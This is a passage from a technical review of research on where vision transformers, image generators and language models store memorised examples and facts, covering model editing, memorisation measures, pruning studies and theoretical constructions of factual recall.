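| *APLA* | The best performance on a new task | One attention matrix in each layer | Attention output |

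Yang's and Huang's results can both be true. If attention strongly influences predictions for many kinds of image, changing its weights should alter many of those predictions, which is poor locality. Feed-forward layers may have less influence overall but respond to a narrower range of images, which would make them safer to fine-tune. This explanation is an inference from the designs of the two studies. To test it, researchers would have to apply the same change to both kinds of layer and measure influence and locality on the same images.

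Huang and colleagues report good locality from an edit to attention, which is still in some tension with the damage Yang and colleagues saw when fine-tuning attention. But Yang and colleagues' benchmark also suggests that this damage is not inevitable. LoRA, which makes only small, low-rank changes to attention weights throughout the model, preserved locality well, although it generalised poorly. Huang and colleagues' edit, which removes a few features and then corrects for the side effects, is also much more selective than retraining the attention weights of three whole layers.

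Neither result settles where a ViT stores what a volleyball looks like, because a component's influence and the side effects of changing it both depend on how the whole network responds.

### From corrected mistakes to stored knowledge

Most vision edits also try to correct a mistake, while edits to facts try to replace correct knowledge. Before editing, GPT-J correctly places the university in Spain, whereas the ViT wrongly calls a volleyball match basketball. The ViT may already have stored what volleyball looks like, since Vilas and colleagues found that misclassified images often contain patches that rank the right class first. A successful edit may therefore only help the model use what it has stored. According to *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025), research on where to edit vision models has largely been limited to correcting individual images in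 this way.

A successful edit shows that changing a particular part of a model is enough to change its answer. If the change carries over to similar inputs and does not affect others, editing that part also controls the answer fairly selectively. For the edit to support the claim that the knowledge is stored there, equally well-optimised edits elsewhere should fail, and the old answer should not return when the input changes. ROME edits succeed at many layers, so they do not meet the first condition. Superficial edits, after which the old answer can return, cast doubt on the second.

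Hase and colleagues' experiment on GPT-J has not been repeated for vision transformers. It would compare causal tracing and editing on the same images at every layer, and the results could help developers choose which layers to edit. *X-Edit* (2026) combines causal tracing with an exact formula for changing weights to correct errors in medical ViTs. If tracing predicts successful edits as poorly in these models as it does in GPT-J, developers would do better to choose layers by trying edits at different layers.

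## Locating memorised training images in vision models

A single photograph is much easier to exclude from training data than a whole category such as zebras, which would require finding and removing every picture of one. Researchers can train some models with the photograph and others without it, and any consistent difference between them must come from that photograph. Meehan and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to show that encoders remember individual images. Other studies have tried to find where in the network these memories are stored.

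### Leaving one image out

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, describe a common definition of memorisation, called leave-one-out. A model has memorised a training example if its prediction for that example would change significantly had the example been absent from training. For an image $x$ with training label $y$, the score is

$$M(x) = P(\text{model predicts } y \mid x \text{ in training}) - P(\text{model predicts } y \mid x \text{ left out}) .$$

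Suppose researchers train a classifier many times on a collection that includes a photograph of a zebra half hidden by a fence, and 90% of the resulting models label the photograph "zebra". If only 30% do so when training excludes the photograph, its memorisation score is the difference, 0.6. For an ordinary picture of a zebra, the figures might be 98% with the picture and 97% without it, a score of 0.01, because models can learn almost everything they need from the other pictures. A low score therefore doesn't mean the model has learned little about zebras.

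Retraining a model for every image takes a lot of compute, so many studies use mislabelled images instead. If a picture of a cat has the random label "truck", the model can't learn that answer from other pictures, so a model that gives it must have memorised the example.

### Layers and units in self-supervised encoders

Self-supervised encoders have no labels to predict. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, therefore altered each image in several ways, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and measured how far apart an encoder placed the altered versions. They compared the average distance $d_f$ in an encoder trained on the image with the distance $d_g$ in an encoder trained without it:

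$$m(x) = \frac{d_g - d_f}{d_g + d_f} .$$

If the distances are 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If they are 0.20 and 0.22, the score is about 0.05. In practice, the second encoder was trained without 5,000 images at once, so the score for one image also includes the effect of removing any similar images in that group.

To locate memorisation, the researchers calculated this score from the output of each layer and averaged it over many images. They tested four convolutional ResNets and two sizes of ViT, using several training methods, including DINO and MAE. In the smallest ResNet, the score rose from 0.091 in the first layer to 0.308 in the eighth. Each output includes the effects of earlier layers, so they also subtracted the previous layer's score. This showed that each layer added a similar amount, between 0.027 and 0.034. For the 50 most memorised images, the score reached 0.817,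 but even for these very unusual images it built up across the whole network rather than in a single layer.

In a small ViT trained as an MAE on CIFAR-10, the feed-forward layers added more to the score than the attention layers.

| Block | Increase in attention layer | Increase in feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 0.009 | 0.023 |
| Sum over blocks 2 to 12 | 0.085 | 0.189 |

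Wang and colleagues conclude that ViTs memorise mainly in their feed-forward layers, as earlier work had reported for language models. These layers account for 69% of the increase in the table, but they also hold about two-thirds of a block's weights, so feed-forward and attention layers contribute about equally for their size. Size alone can't explain the increases, because the ResNet layer with the largest increase had half as many weights as each of the next two layers. A layer may also raise the score by amplifying a difference that earlier layers produced, without itself storing anything about the image.

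The pattern hardly depended on the training method. In the last block of a larger ViT trained on ImageNet, the score was 0.271 with DINO and 0.274 with MAE. Scores for single neurons had given almost opposite patterns for an MAE and a supervised ViT, but those scores measured influence on a class label, and neither the DINO nor the MAE encoder here was trained with labels.

#### Units that respond to one image

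The second measure applies to single units, which are neurons or the channels of a convolutional layer. It compares a unit's average activation on the training image that activates it most, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average on all the others, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$u = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}} .$$

A unit with averages of 9 and 1 scores 0.8. High-scoring units appeared in every layer, including the first. In a self-supervised ResNet, most units were more selective for one image than for one class. In a supervised network of the same design, most units in the later layers were more selective for classes.

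Because this measure needs no second encoder, it takes little computation but is weaker evidence of memorisation. A unit may fire strongly for one photograph because the photograph contains a rare feature that the encoder would have learned without it. The images that activated the most selective units also tended to have high leave-one-out scores, which is some evidence that the measure detects memorisation. However, some units remained highly selective when the researchers trained a ViT with differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of any single image on the weights. Either the limit was too loose to prevent memorisation, or the measure also counts units that detect rare features.

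### Mislabelled images in classifiers

The gradual build-up in self-supervised encoders fits an earlier result on classifiers. Maini and colleagues tested a belief that many researchers held before 2023, that a network memorises difficult examples in its last few layers. They used two ResNets and a small ViT, and usually gave random false labels to 10% of the training images.

They first replaced the weights of one layer at a time with that layer's weights from earlier in training. Doing this to the final layers hardly affected the models' ability to reproduce the false labels. In a small ResNet, they then reset a single layer completely and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their false labels, although those images were not used to retrain the layer. The other layers must have held enough information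 to produce those labels.

The researchers also switched off channels one by one, starting with the most important for a given image, until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, and the channels were scattered over many layers. They conclude that a few neurons spread across the network hold each memorised example. However, the number for mislabelled images may instead be low because everything else the network has learned about cats counts against the label "truck", so that a small disturbance changes the answer even if many neurons support it.

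Training can also direct memorisation to chosen neurons. Maini and colleagues reserved some neurons in each layer for particular examples and activated them only when those examples appeared in training. On CIFAR-10, switching off the reserved neurons afterwards lowered accuracy on the false labels from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%. Ordinary training doesn't reserve neurons for particular examples, so the result doesn't show that ordinarily trained models also store memorised examples in separate neurons.

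*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, concludes that researchers can localise memorisation but don't agree on the details. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) suggests that differences in definitions and experimental set-ups may explain the disagreement. It also tested 12 classification tasks and found that where a language model memorises false labels depends on the task.

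### Separating memorised examples by curvature

Searching neurons one at a time could miss a direction in the weights that involves many neurons. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in both language models and ViTs. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Curvature is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction.

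The loss on a memorised example usually has high curvature in some directions, because the answer depends on precise weights. But these directions differ from one example to the next. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 for a single memorised photograph and zero for 999 others, while a second has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. Averaged over all the photographs, their curvatures are 0.05 and 1. The first direction matters most for the memorised photograph but is almost flat on average, so removing the flattest directions should remove memorised examples and leave shared abilities mostly intact.

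To split a feed-forward weight matrix $W$, the researchers collect its input vectors $a$ and the gradients $g$ of the loss at its output, then calculate two averages:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}] .$$

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ and $u_i$ of $G$ are the main directions of the inputs and gradients, and the eigenvalues $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$ measure their strength. The matrix is then a sum of components, one for each pair of directions:

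$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^{\top} W v_j)\, u_i v_j^{\top} .$$

The product $\lambda_i \mu_j$ estimates the average curvature of each component. The researchers keep the components with the highest products, up to a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. This split doesn't require knowing which examples the model has memorised, although the researchers used such examples to choose which layers to edit.

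#### The result in a vision transformer

Merullo and colleagues trained a ViT-Base on ImageNet with random false labels on 10% of the images. They then edited the feed-forward layers in the first and last blocks, keeping 75% of the total curvature.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images given their false label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Mislabelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
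| New images classified correctly | 67.0% | 71.7% |

After the edit, the model gave mislabelled images their true label almost as often as it classified new images correctly, as we would expect if it now treated the mislabelled images as new. A simpler edit, which removed the weakest components of each matrix without measuring curvature, suppressed the false labels equally well but raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%.

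The false labels therefore depended on flat directions in these two layers. Other layers may also have held information about the labels, since breaking one necessary step is enough to stop the model from producing them.

#### Fact recall in a language model

The researchers also edited three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could recite exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. It also weakened other abilities to different degrees.

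| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Recalling facts was much more fragile than finding them in a supplied text. Accuracy generally fell most for rarer facts. It fell by 78% relative to its original level for the CEOs of companies, but barely changed for the largest cities of countries. The ranking of facts by frequency is approximate because it came from an earlier model trained on different data.

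The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues caution that flat directions may contain precise mechanisms, such as those for arithmetic, as well as memorised answers. They do not claim to have removed memories completely, and expect that some could return after further training.

### The dispute over copied images in generators

Some prompts make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce a nearly exact copy of a training image, whatever noise it starts from. Retraining such a large model without one image to test for memorisation is impractical, so the main studies identify memorisation by comparing the output with the training image.

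#### A few neurons for each image

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched for neurons responsible for 500 memorised prompts. They looked only in the cross-attention layers, at the value matrices that carry information from the prompt into the image network. Switching off neurons in the convolutional layers had not stopped the copying. For each prompt, their method, NeMo, has two steps:

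1. Switch off neurons whose activation is far from its average on ordinary prompts. Widen the selection until the model's first estimates of the noise no longer look alike for different starting points.
2. Switch these neurons back on in turn, and drop any that the model can use again without returning to the memorised image.

The search found a median of four neurons for exact copies and 21 for partial copies, which repeat only parts of a training image, such as its background. For 28 prompts, it found a single neuron. For exact copies, switching off the selected neurons reduced the typical similarity between the generated image and the original from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Switching off random neurons left it at 0.80.

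It is hard to see how one neuron could hold a whole photograph. Two of the neurons accounted for 17% of the exact copies, and one of these was linked to several podcast covers. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe the neurons as triggers and say that other parts of the network do the copying. Their comparison with other methods supports this reading, because adding four random tokens to the prompt also lowered the similarity to 0.09 without changing any weights.

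#### Bringing the images back

In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) challenged the assumption that memorisation is local by testing whether the images were still in the model after pruning. The team, which included all five NeMo researchers, pruned the neurons for a memorised image, then used 50 steps to adjust the vectors that represent its prompt so that the model would reproduce the image. They also tested Wanda, a method that prunes weights in the feed-forward output layers. An image counted as copied if at least one of ten outputs had a similarity above 0.7.

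| Images and model | Copied with the original prompt | Copied with adjusted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, no pruning | 98% | Not given |
| Memorised, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Not memorised, no pruning | 0% | 0% |

The model seems to have relied on its memory of each picture, not just on a detailed description in the adjusted vectors, because the same procedure failed for images it had not memorised (last row of the table). Reliably reproducing one of those took more than 500 steps, whereas a single step brought back most of the images pruned with NeMo.

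Kowalczuk and colleagues also report that different vectors can produce the same image through different activations, and that different pruning methods select different weights as important for it. They conclude that memorisation is not local. The experiment shows that the image is not held only in the pruned neurons. It is weaker evidence that the image is spread throughout the network, because several paths through the network might lead to one compact store that neither pruning method removed. Fine-tuning the whole model against the adjusted vectors removed images more reliably, but it can't show where they were stored because it changes every weight.

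Both studies used the same older model. Its successors were trained on more carefully filtered data with fewer duplicates, and no comparable set of memorised prompts exists for them.

#### Follow-ups in 2026

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) argues for a local account. The attention heads it selects contain 61.4% of the neurons found by NeMo, and 77.1% of those in the first four layers. This overlap supports the claim that memorised prompts take effect in early attention layers. But both methods select components separately for each memorised prompt, so the overlap doesn't rule out that other inputs could bring back the image.

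*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the leave-one-out definition of memorisation to image generators. In small experiments on ImageNet, it compares models trained with and without ten images at a time. It links the effect of leaving out an image to the curvature of the loss with respect to that image rather than the weights. It is still unclear whether curvature is the main part of that effect.

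*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) uses "localizing" to mean finding the parts of a generated picture that copy a training image. This can help to identify a partial copy, but not the weights responsible for it.

### From single images to general visual knowledge

A model learns what zebras look like from many pictures, so it need not store that knowledge in the same place as its memory of one photograph. In the ViT that Merullo and colleagues edited, removing nearly all the memorised false labels improved the recognition of new images, so general knowledge and memorised examples were at least partly separate.

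The separation is less clear for real photographs with no false labels. When Wang and colleagues took a self-supervised ResNet and removed the 10% of units most selective for single images, the accuracy of a classifier using its output fell from 70.4% to 49.2%. Removing random units lowered it only to 56.8%. Unlike a random false label, an unusual photograph may teach an encoder features that help classify many other pictures. Similarly, when Maini and colleagues switched off their reserved neurons, most of the correctly labelled images that the network then got wrong were unusual or ambiguous.

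The link between a face and a name falls between a memorised photograph and general knowledge of a class. If the training set contains only a few pictures of a person, the link might depend on flat directions in the weights, as rare facts seem to in OLMo-2. Merullo and colleagues tested their ViT only on class labels, so their results don't settle this. Researchers could test it by comparing a model trained with pictures of a person to one trained without any of them.

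In image generators, too, single images and general concepts need different tests. A model that can no longer copy one photograph of a car should still be able to draw cars. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that an existing attack for recovering erased concepts failed to recover images removed by pruning. The blocks where a generator uses the name of a style or character may therefore be a poor guide to where it stores a particular training image.

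## Proofs and small models of how facts can be stored

Experiments on trained models can show which components a model relies on to recall a fact or process an image. They reveal much less about how many facts a set of weights could hold, or how the weights would have to be arranged to hold them. Researchers study these questions by proving what a simplified Transformer can do and by training small models on invented facts. This work has led to two theories, one that facts are stored in the weight matrices and another that they are stored in the vectors that represent people, places and other subjects.

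### Facts in a weight matrix

The first theory treats a weight matrix as an associative memory, which returns a stored vector when it receives the vector paired with it. It resembles the key–value reading of a feed-forward layer, but a single matrix is enough. To store a pair, one multiplies the output vector $u$ by the transposed input vector $e^{\top}$. This outer product is itself a matrix, and the memory is the sum over all pairs:

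$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top} ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the answer that belongs to input $x$.

Suppose that France has the vector $(1, 0)$ and Japan $(0.6, 0.8)$, while the outputs Paris and Tokyo have the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Storing both capitals gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} .$$

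Multiplying $W$ by the vector for France gives $(1, 0.6)$, a score of 1 for Paris and 0.6 for Tokyo. Multiplying it by the vector for Japan gives $(0.6, 1)$. The wrong capital gets a score above 0 because the vectors for the two countries overlap, but the right capital still scores higher.

This tolerance for overlap lets the matrix hold far more facts. If all input vectors of length $d$ were at right angles to each other, nothing would leak between facts, but the matrix could hold only $d$ facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that with fixed random vectors the capacity grows in proportion to $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result for a single matrix requires every input to have a different answer. A feed-forward layer with $m$ neurons can hold a number of pairs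 proportional to $md$, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

They then considered facts with a subject and a relation, using a Transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. It can answer every question correctly if the number of either attention weights or feed-forward weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In one construction, attention adds the vectors of the subject and the relation, and the feed-forward layer looks up the combination. In the other, some attention heads map the subject to all of its answers, others map the relation to all of its answers, and only the correct answer is in both groups. This second construction closely resembles the sums that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. It relies on an assumption in the proof that no answer belongs to two relations, so a city couldn't be both a birthplace and a workplace.

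When Nichani and colleagues trained small models on such facts, the number a model could memorise grew linearly with its total parameter count. Additional attention weights could make up for missing feed-forward weights, as long as attention was large enough to find the subject and relation in the prompt. The Transformer architecture therefore doesn't determine whether attention or feed-forward layers hold a fact, which may be one reason experiments on different language models disagree about where facts are stored.

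The order in which a model learns may also explain some wrong answers. In a simplified model with many more subjects than relations, the researchers proved that training passes through a stage in which the answer depends only on the relation. During this stage, the model names a random capital when asked for the capital of France. It learns to use the subject later.

#### Why a lookup needs a nonlinear step

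*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives a feed-forward memory simple enough to check by hand. All the vectors are at right angles to one another, and every relation links each subject to a different answer. Each pair of subject and answer, such as Alice and New York, has one neuron. Its key is the sum of the vectors for Alice and for every relation that links her to New York. Its value is the vector for New York, and its activation is the square of the match between key and input.

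For the input "Alice" plus "born in", this neuron matches both parts and has an activation of $2^2 = 4$, so New York scores 4. Any other city gets a total of 2, with 1 from a neuron that matches only "Alice" and 1 from a neuron that matches only "born in". Without the squaring, New York and the other cities would tie at 2. The memory's response to the combination must therefore be stronger than the sum of its responses to the parts. Google DeepMind's team derived the same requirement for the names of athletes.

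Huang and colleagues kept this memory fixed and trained only the attention weights on a new task. Given two subjects with their answers, the model had to infer and write out the relation, then answer for a third subject. Eight training examples were often enough for high accuracy. Learning to use stored facts can therefore take far less data than storing them, at least when training supplies the correct relation as an intermediate step.

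### Facts in the embeddings

Nichani and colleagues proved that no arrangement can store random facts in much less space than theirs. They counted only the network's weights and took the subjects' vectors as given. In an ordinary language model, training also adjusts these vectors, which form a table of embeddings with one row per token.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* asks what a model can do with this freedom. In its answer, each subject's embedding is a superposition of the subject's attributes, meaning a sum of vectors that stand for them. The feed-forward layer holds no facts and only selects the attribute that the relation asks for. The main result for single facts, Theorem 4.1, covers $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, each of which gives every subject a different attribute from one shared pool. A one-layer Transformer can answer all $NR$ questions with an embedding dimension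 of

$$d = 6R \log_2 N + 1$$

and a feed-forward network whose width grows only as $R \log N$. The proof builds the model as follows:

1. Give each attribute a code of $6 \log_2 N$ entries, each either 1 or −1.
2. Build each subject's embedding by writing the codes of its $R$ attributes one after another, followed by a zero.
3. Give relation number $j$ an embedding of zeros that ends in the number $j$.
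4. Let attention add the two embeddings. The result contains all the subject's attributes and the number of the relation.
5. Let the feed-forward network calculate a penalty $p = 2|\ell - j|$ for each block $\ell$ of the embedding, and replace every entry $v$ of that block with $[v - p]_+ - [-v - p]_+$, where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero.

The penalty is zero only for the requested block, where the formula returns $v$ unchanged. For every other block the penalty is at least 2. Since $v$ is 1 or −1, both brackets become zero and the block adds nothing to the sum. The sum is therefore the code of the right attribute.

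#### One million subjects and ten relations

For a million subjects, $\log_2 N$ is about 19.93. With ten relations, the embedding dimension is $6 \times 10 \times 19.93 + 1$, or about 1,197. Rounding the length of each code up to 120 entries raises the dimension to 1,201.

The theorem doesn't state the base of its logarithm, but the lemma behind it uses base 2. Natural logarithms would give a dimension of about 830, which the proof doesn't support. The proof draws the codes at random and bounds the probability that any two of them overlap too much. With base 2, this probability is at most $N^{-0.4}$, or 0.4% for a million codes. With natural logarithms, the same calculation gives a bound of about 75, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A smaller dimension might still work, but proving it would need a different argument.

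The logarithm describes the length of one vector, not the total storage. A table with a million rows of about 1,200 entries each uses 1.2 billion entries to store ten million facts, or about 120 per fact. The model has about as many parameters as an associative memory, because the facts are stored in the embedding table instead of the weight matrices. It needs less computation, however, because it reads only the rows for the tokens in its input, and a feed-forward network with a few thousand neurons can handle all million subjects.

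The same paper gives a version with one attention head per relation and no feed-forward network. As in the first theory, either attention or feed-forward layers can store the facts.

### What small models learn

A proof that an arrangement exists doesn't show that training will find it. The researchers therefore trained one-layer Transformers on 4,096 subjects with random attributes for 2 to 16 relations. They repeated the training with the subject embeddings frozen at random values, as the associative-memory theory assumes.

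| | Learned embeddings | Frozen random embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tested dimension that holds 16 relations | 128 | 512 |
| Growth of the dimension with more subjects, at a fixed feed-forward width | Logarithmic | Roughly proportional |
| Reading attributes from the embeddings with a linear map | Nearly perfect | Chance |
| Accuracy on new facts after resetting the embeddings | Substantial | Near chance |

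The growth rates match both theories. Doubling the number of subjects adds a constant amount to the required dimension when embeddings are learned, and roughly doubles it when embeddings are frozen and the feed-forward width is fixed. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the formula gives 1,153 dimensions, but training succeeded with 128.

Two interventions tested how the learned models retrieve an attribute. In the first, the researchers made the smallest change to a subject's vector that, according to the linear readouts, would replace its attribute for one relation. The model's answer usually changed accordingly for that relation and stayed the same for the others. The researchers tried several versions of each change and reported the best, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

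The second, more convincing intervention kept the trained network frozen and used embeddings calculated to encode a completely new set of invented facts. Without further training, the feed-forward layer answered many questions about the new facts correctly. A layer that had memorised the old facts couldn't do this, so the trained layer must have learned a general way of selecting an attribute, as the theory predicts.

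Models too small to hold all the facts also make errors that follow a pattern. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, a learned model was right 59% of the time, and 84% of its errors gave another attribute of the same subject. Random errors would do so 0.37% of the time. A model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy made this kind of error in 39% of cases. The researchers compare the pattern to language models that confuse one capital city with another. The comparison is loose, because naming the wrong capital means using the right relation with the wrong subject, whereas most errors here used the wrong relation with the right subject.

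#### Signs of the same structure in pre-trained models

The tests on pre-trained language models are preliminary. The linear readouts that recovered many attributes from a subject's vector work less well on the starting embeddings. For facts about people, their average score was 0.44 on the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually 50% to 80% of the way through the network. This fits the evidence that early layers gradually enrich a subject's vector. Also, a name that spans several tokens has no single row in the embedding table.

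Those facts came from a list compiled by the language model Claude, so the researchers repeated the test with a human-curated list. The readout's first choice was right 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The researchers ran the causal tests only on the small models, so it is still unknown whether later layers in pre-trained models select attributes the same way.

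### Questions that chain several facts

The theories differ more on multi-step questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of this person?" According to *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, a model that answers without writing out intermediate steps has two options. It can keep the embeddings short and store the facts in the feed-forward layers, whose width then grows with the total number of facts. Or it can store the answer to every possible chain of relations in the subject's embedding, whose dimension then grows as $R^k \log N$ for chains of $k$ steps, where $R$ is the number of relations. With ten relations and three steps, the embedding would need room for 1,000 answers instead of the ten needed for one step.

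A lower bound in the paper shows that this trade-off is close to unavoidable for a model that answers in one pass, although the bound and the constructions do not match for embeddings of intermediate size. Writing out the intermediate steps removes the problem. Once the model has written the wife's name, the name becomes a new input token, and its embedding supplies her attributes. The model then has to select only one attribute at a time. A single layer is enough, with embeddings only slightly longer than those for single facts.

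In experiments with 2,048 subjects, models with learned embeddings were almost always right when they wrote out the steps, even with four steps and 16 relations. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to answer directly. Models with frozen embeddings failed in nearly all settings, with or without written steps. The training data included the correct intermediate answers, so the experiments show that a small model can use this method, but not that it would discover it unaided.

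Some vision–language models answer better after naming the person in a picture, perhaps partly because they then have access to the embeddings of the written name.

### Geometry that training did not require

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, that embeddings can hold more than a lookup needs. They trained models to memorise a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. In some training examples, the model had to name a given node's neighbour. In others, it was given the last node of a path and had to name the first node after the centre. In the test, the model had to do the second task for paths it had seen only as separate links.

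An associative memory gives nodes arbitrary embeddings $\Phi$, stores the links between them in a matrix $W$, and scores the connection between nodes $u$ and $v$ as $\Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v)$. To find the start of a path, it would have to look up as many as ten links in sequence. The researchers argue that this should be extremely hard to learn when training never shows the intermediate steps. Yet the models reached up to 100% accuracy on unseen paths in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

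A possible explanation is that the model only had to find the starting node closest to the given end, because training had moved the embeddings of nodes on the same path closer together. In the simplest version of this geometric memory, the score for two nodes $u$ and $v$ is the dot product of their embeddings, $\Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$. If a model has learned the links A–B and B–C, a geometric memory places A and C fairly close to each other, while a lookup table contains no connection between them.

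The same clusters appeared when training included only single links and no questions about paths. A lack of capacity didn't force the models into this solution either. On very small graphs, networks with frozen embeddings memorised the links associatively in two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. For the kinds of graph the researchers analysed, the geometric arrangement is also not much simpler than a lookup table. They trace the geometry in a two-layer network to a tendency of training to favour the broadest patterns of connection, but can't yet explain why deeper models learn it instead of memorising the links associatively. They suspect that Transformers mix both kinds of memory.

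These embeddings encode how close subjects are to one another, whereas those in the newer theory encode each subject's own attributes. But in both cases, training put information into the embeddings that would be in a weight matrix under the associative theory. Noroozizadeh and colleagues think the associative view is sufficient for unconnected facts, but that the geometric view becomes necessary when facts depend on one another. They also expect geometric memory to make editing harder, since moving one embedding changes its relation to many others. All their evidence comes from symbolic graphs and models trained from scratch, and they don't claim that it extends to natural language.

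### Models with explicit lookup tables

If a table could hold much of a language model's knowledge, developers might do better to build one in. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, from DeepSeek and Peking University) adds a table called Engram to some layers of a language model. At each position in the text, several fixed formulas turn the last few tokens into row numbers, and the model retrieves those rows. Engram uses several formulas because different phrases can map to the same row. The model then multiplies the retrieved vector by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is near 0 when the vector doesn't fit the context.

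They compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many feed-forward networks (experts) and uses only a few for each token. Keeping total size and computation fixed, they replaced some experts with table rows. The model's loss was lowest when the table received 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token. Moving much more into the table made the model worse, so a table can't replace computation altogether.

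The 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher than its counterpart on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a test of reasoning. The improvement is hard to attribute to stored facts alone, since the gain was larger on reasoning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early layers no longer have to reconstruct common names and phrases, which leaves more layers for other work.

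Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, an architecture from Apple, turn the feed-forward layers themselves into tables. In an ordinary model these layers receive the residual stream, which already mixes information from many tokens. In MemoryLLM, every feed-forward layer receives only the token's starting embedding $X_0$:

$$X_{\ell+1} = X_\ell + \text{Attn}(X_\ell) + \text{FFN}_\ell(X_0) .$$

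Each token in the vocabulary therefore always gets the same output from a given layer. Developers can calculate all the outputs in advance, store them outside the processor's memory and skip the feed-forward computation when the model runs.

This design also makes the keys easier to interpret, because a researcher can run the whole vocabulary through a layer and see which tokens use which keys. In a version with a billion parameters, tokens of the same kind, such as personal names or places, used similar keys. Jaiswal and colleagues report that these layers matter more for retrieving knowledge than for reasoning. But the table has rows for "Michael" and "Jordan" and none for Michael Jordan, so attention has to combine the information from the two rows. This limitation may be part of why the model performs worse than a conventional one. The researchers narrow the gap by giving some feed-forward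 weights access to context again.

Both designs show that a language model can use knowledge stored in an explicit table. They are only indirect evidence about ordinary models, which have to learn any such structure in their existing weights.

### What the theories predict for a vision transformer

Neither theory was originally tested on an image model, and there appears to be no published test of either on a ViT, so the predictions below are inferences.

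A ViT starts from patches and has no embedding for each person or object. If it has a vector that stands for a particular person, its intermediate layers must build that vector from the patches. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* allows for a similar process in language models when a name spans several tokens. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also count structure in later layers as geometric memory.

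This removes the main saving of the geometric solution. A language model can keep its facts in a table and read a few rows at a time, but in a ViT the layers that add attributes to a person's vector must get them from their own weights. Nichani and colleagues' lower bound applies to those weights, so their number would have to grow with the number of facts. The two theories might describe successive stages of one network. Early and middle layers might act as an associative memory that writes several attributes into one vector, and later layers might select among them.

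The theories still predict different results for the later layers. If the later layers look up facts themselves, a linear readout of their input vectors should reveal little about an attribute, and the layers should fail on new facts. If they only select an attribute, several attributes should be readable from the same vector before the selection, and the layers should also work for people with different attributes. A model that is too small should often give another attribute of the right person.

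Ordinary image classification can't distinguish these possibilities. The question is always which class the picture shows, so there is only one relation and nothing to select. A vision–language model receives different questions, but usually in its language half, after the image encoder has finished.

Facts about similar-looking people can be harder to retrieve, because their faces may have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, whereas random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. If the vectors for France and Japan in the first example overlapped by 0.95 instead of 0.6, Paris would score 1 and Tokyo 0.95, and a little interference from other facts could reverse the order. A ViT would have to separate such faces before it could look up facts about them reliably. Clusters of similar vectors are also weak evidence of geometric memory in a ViT, since pictures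 of dogs may have similar vectors just because dogs look alike.

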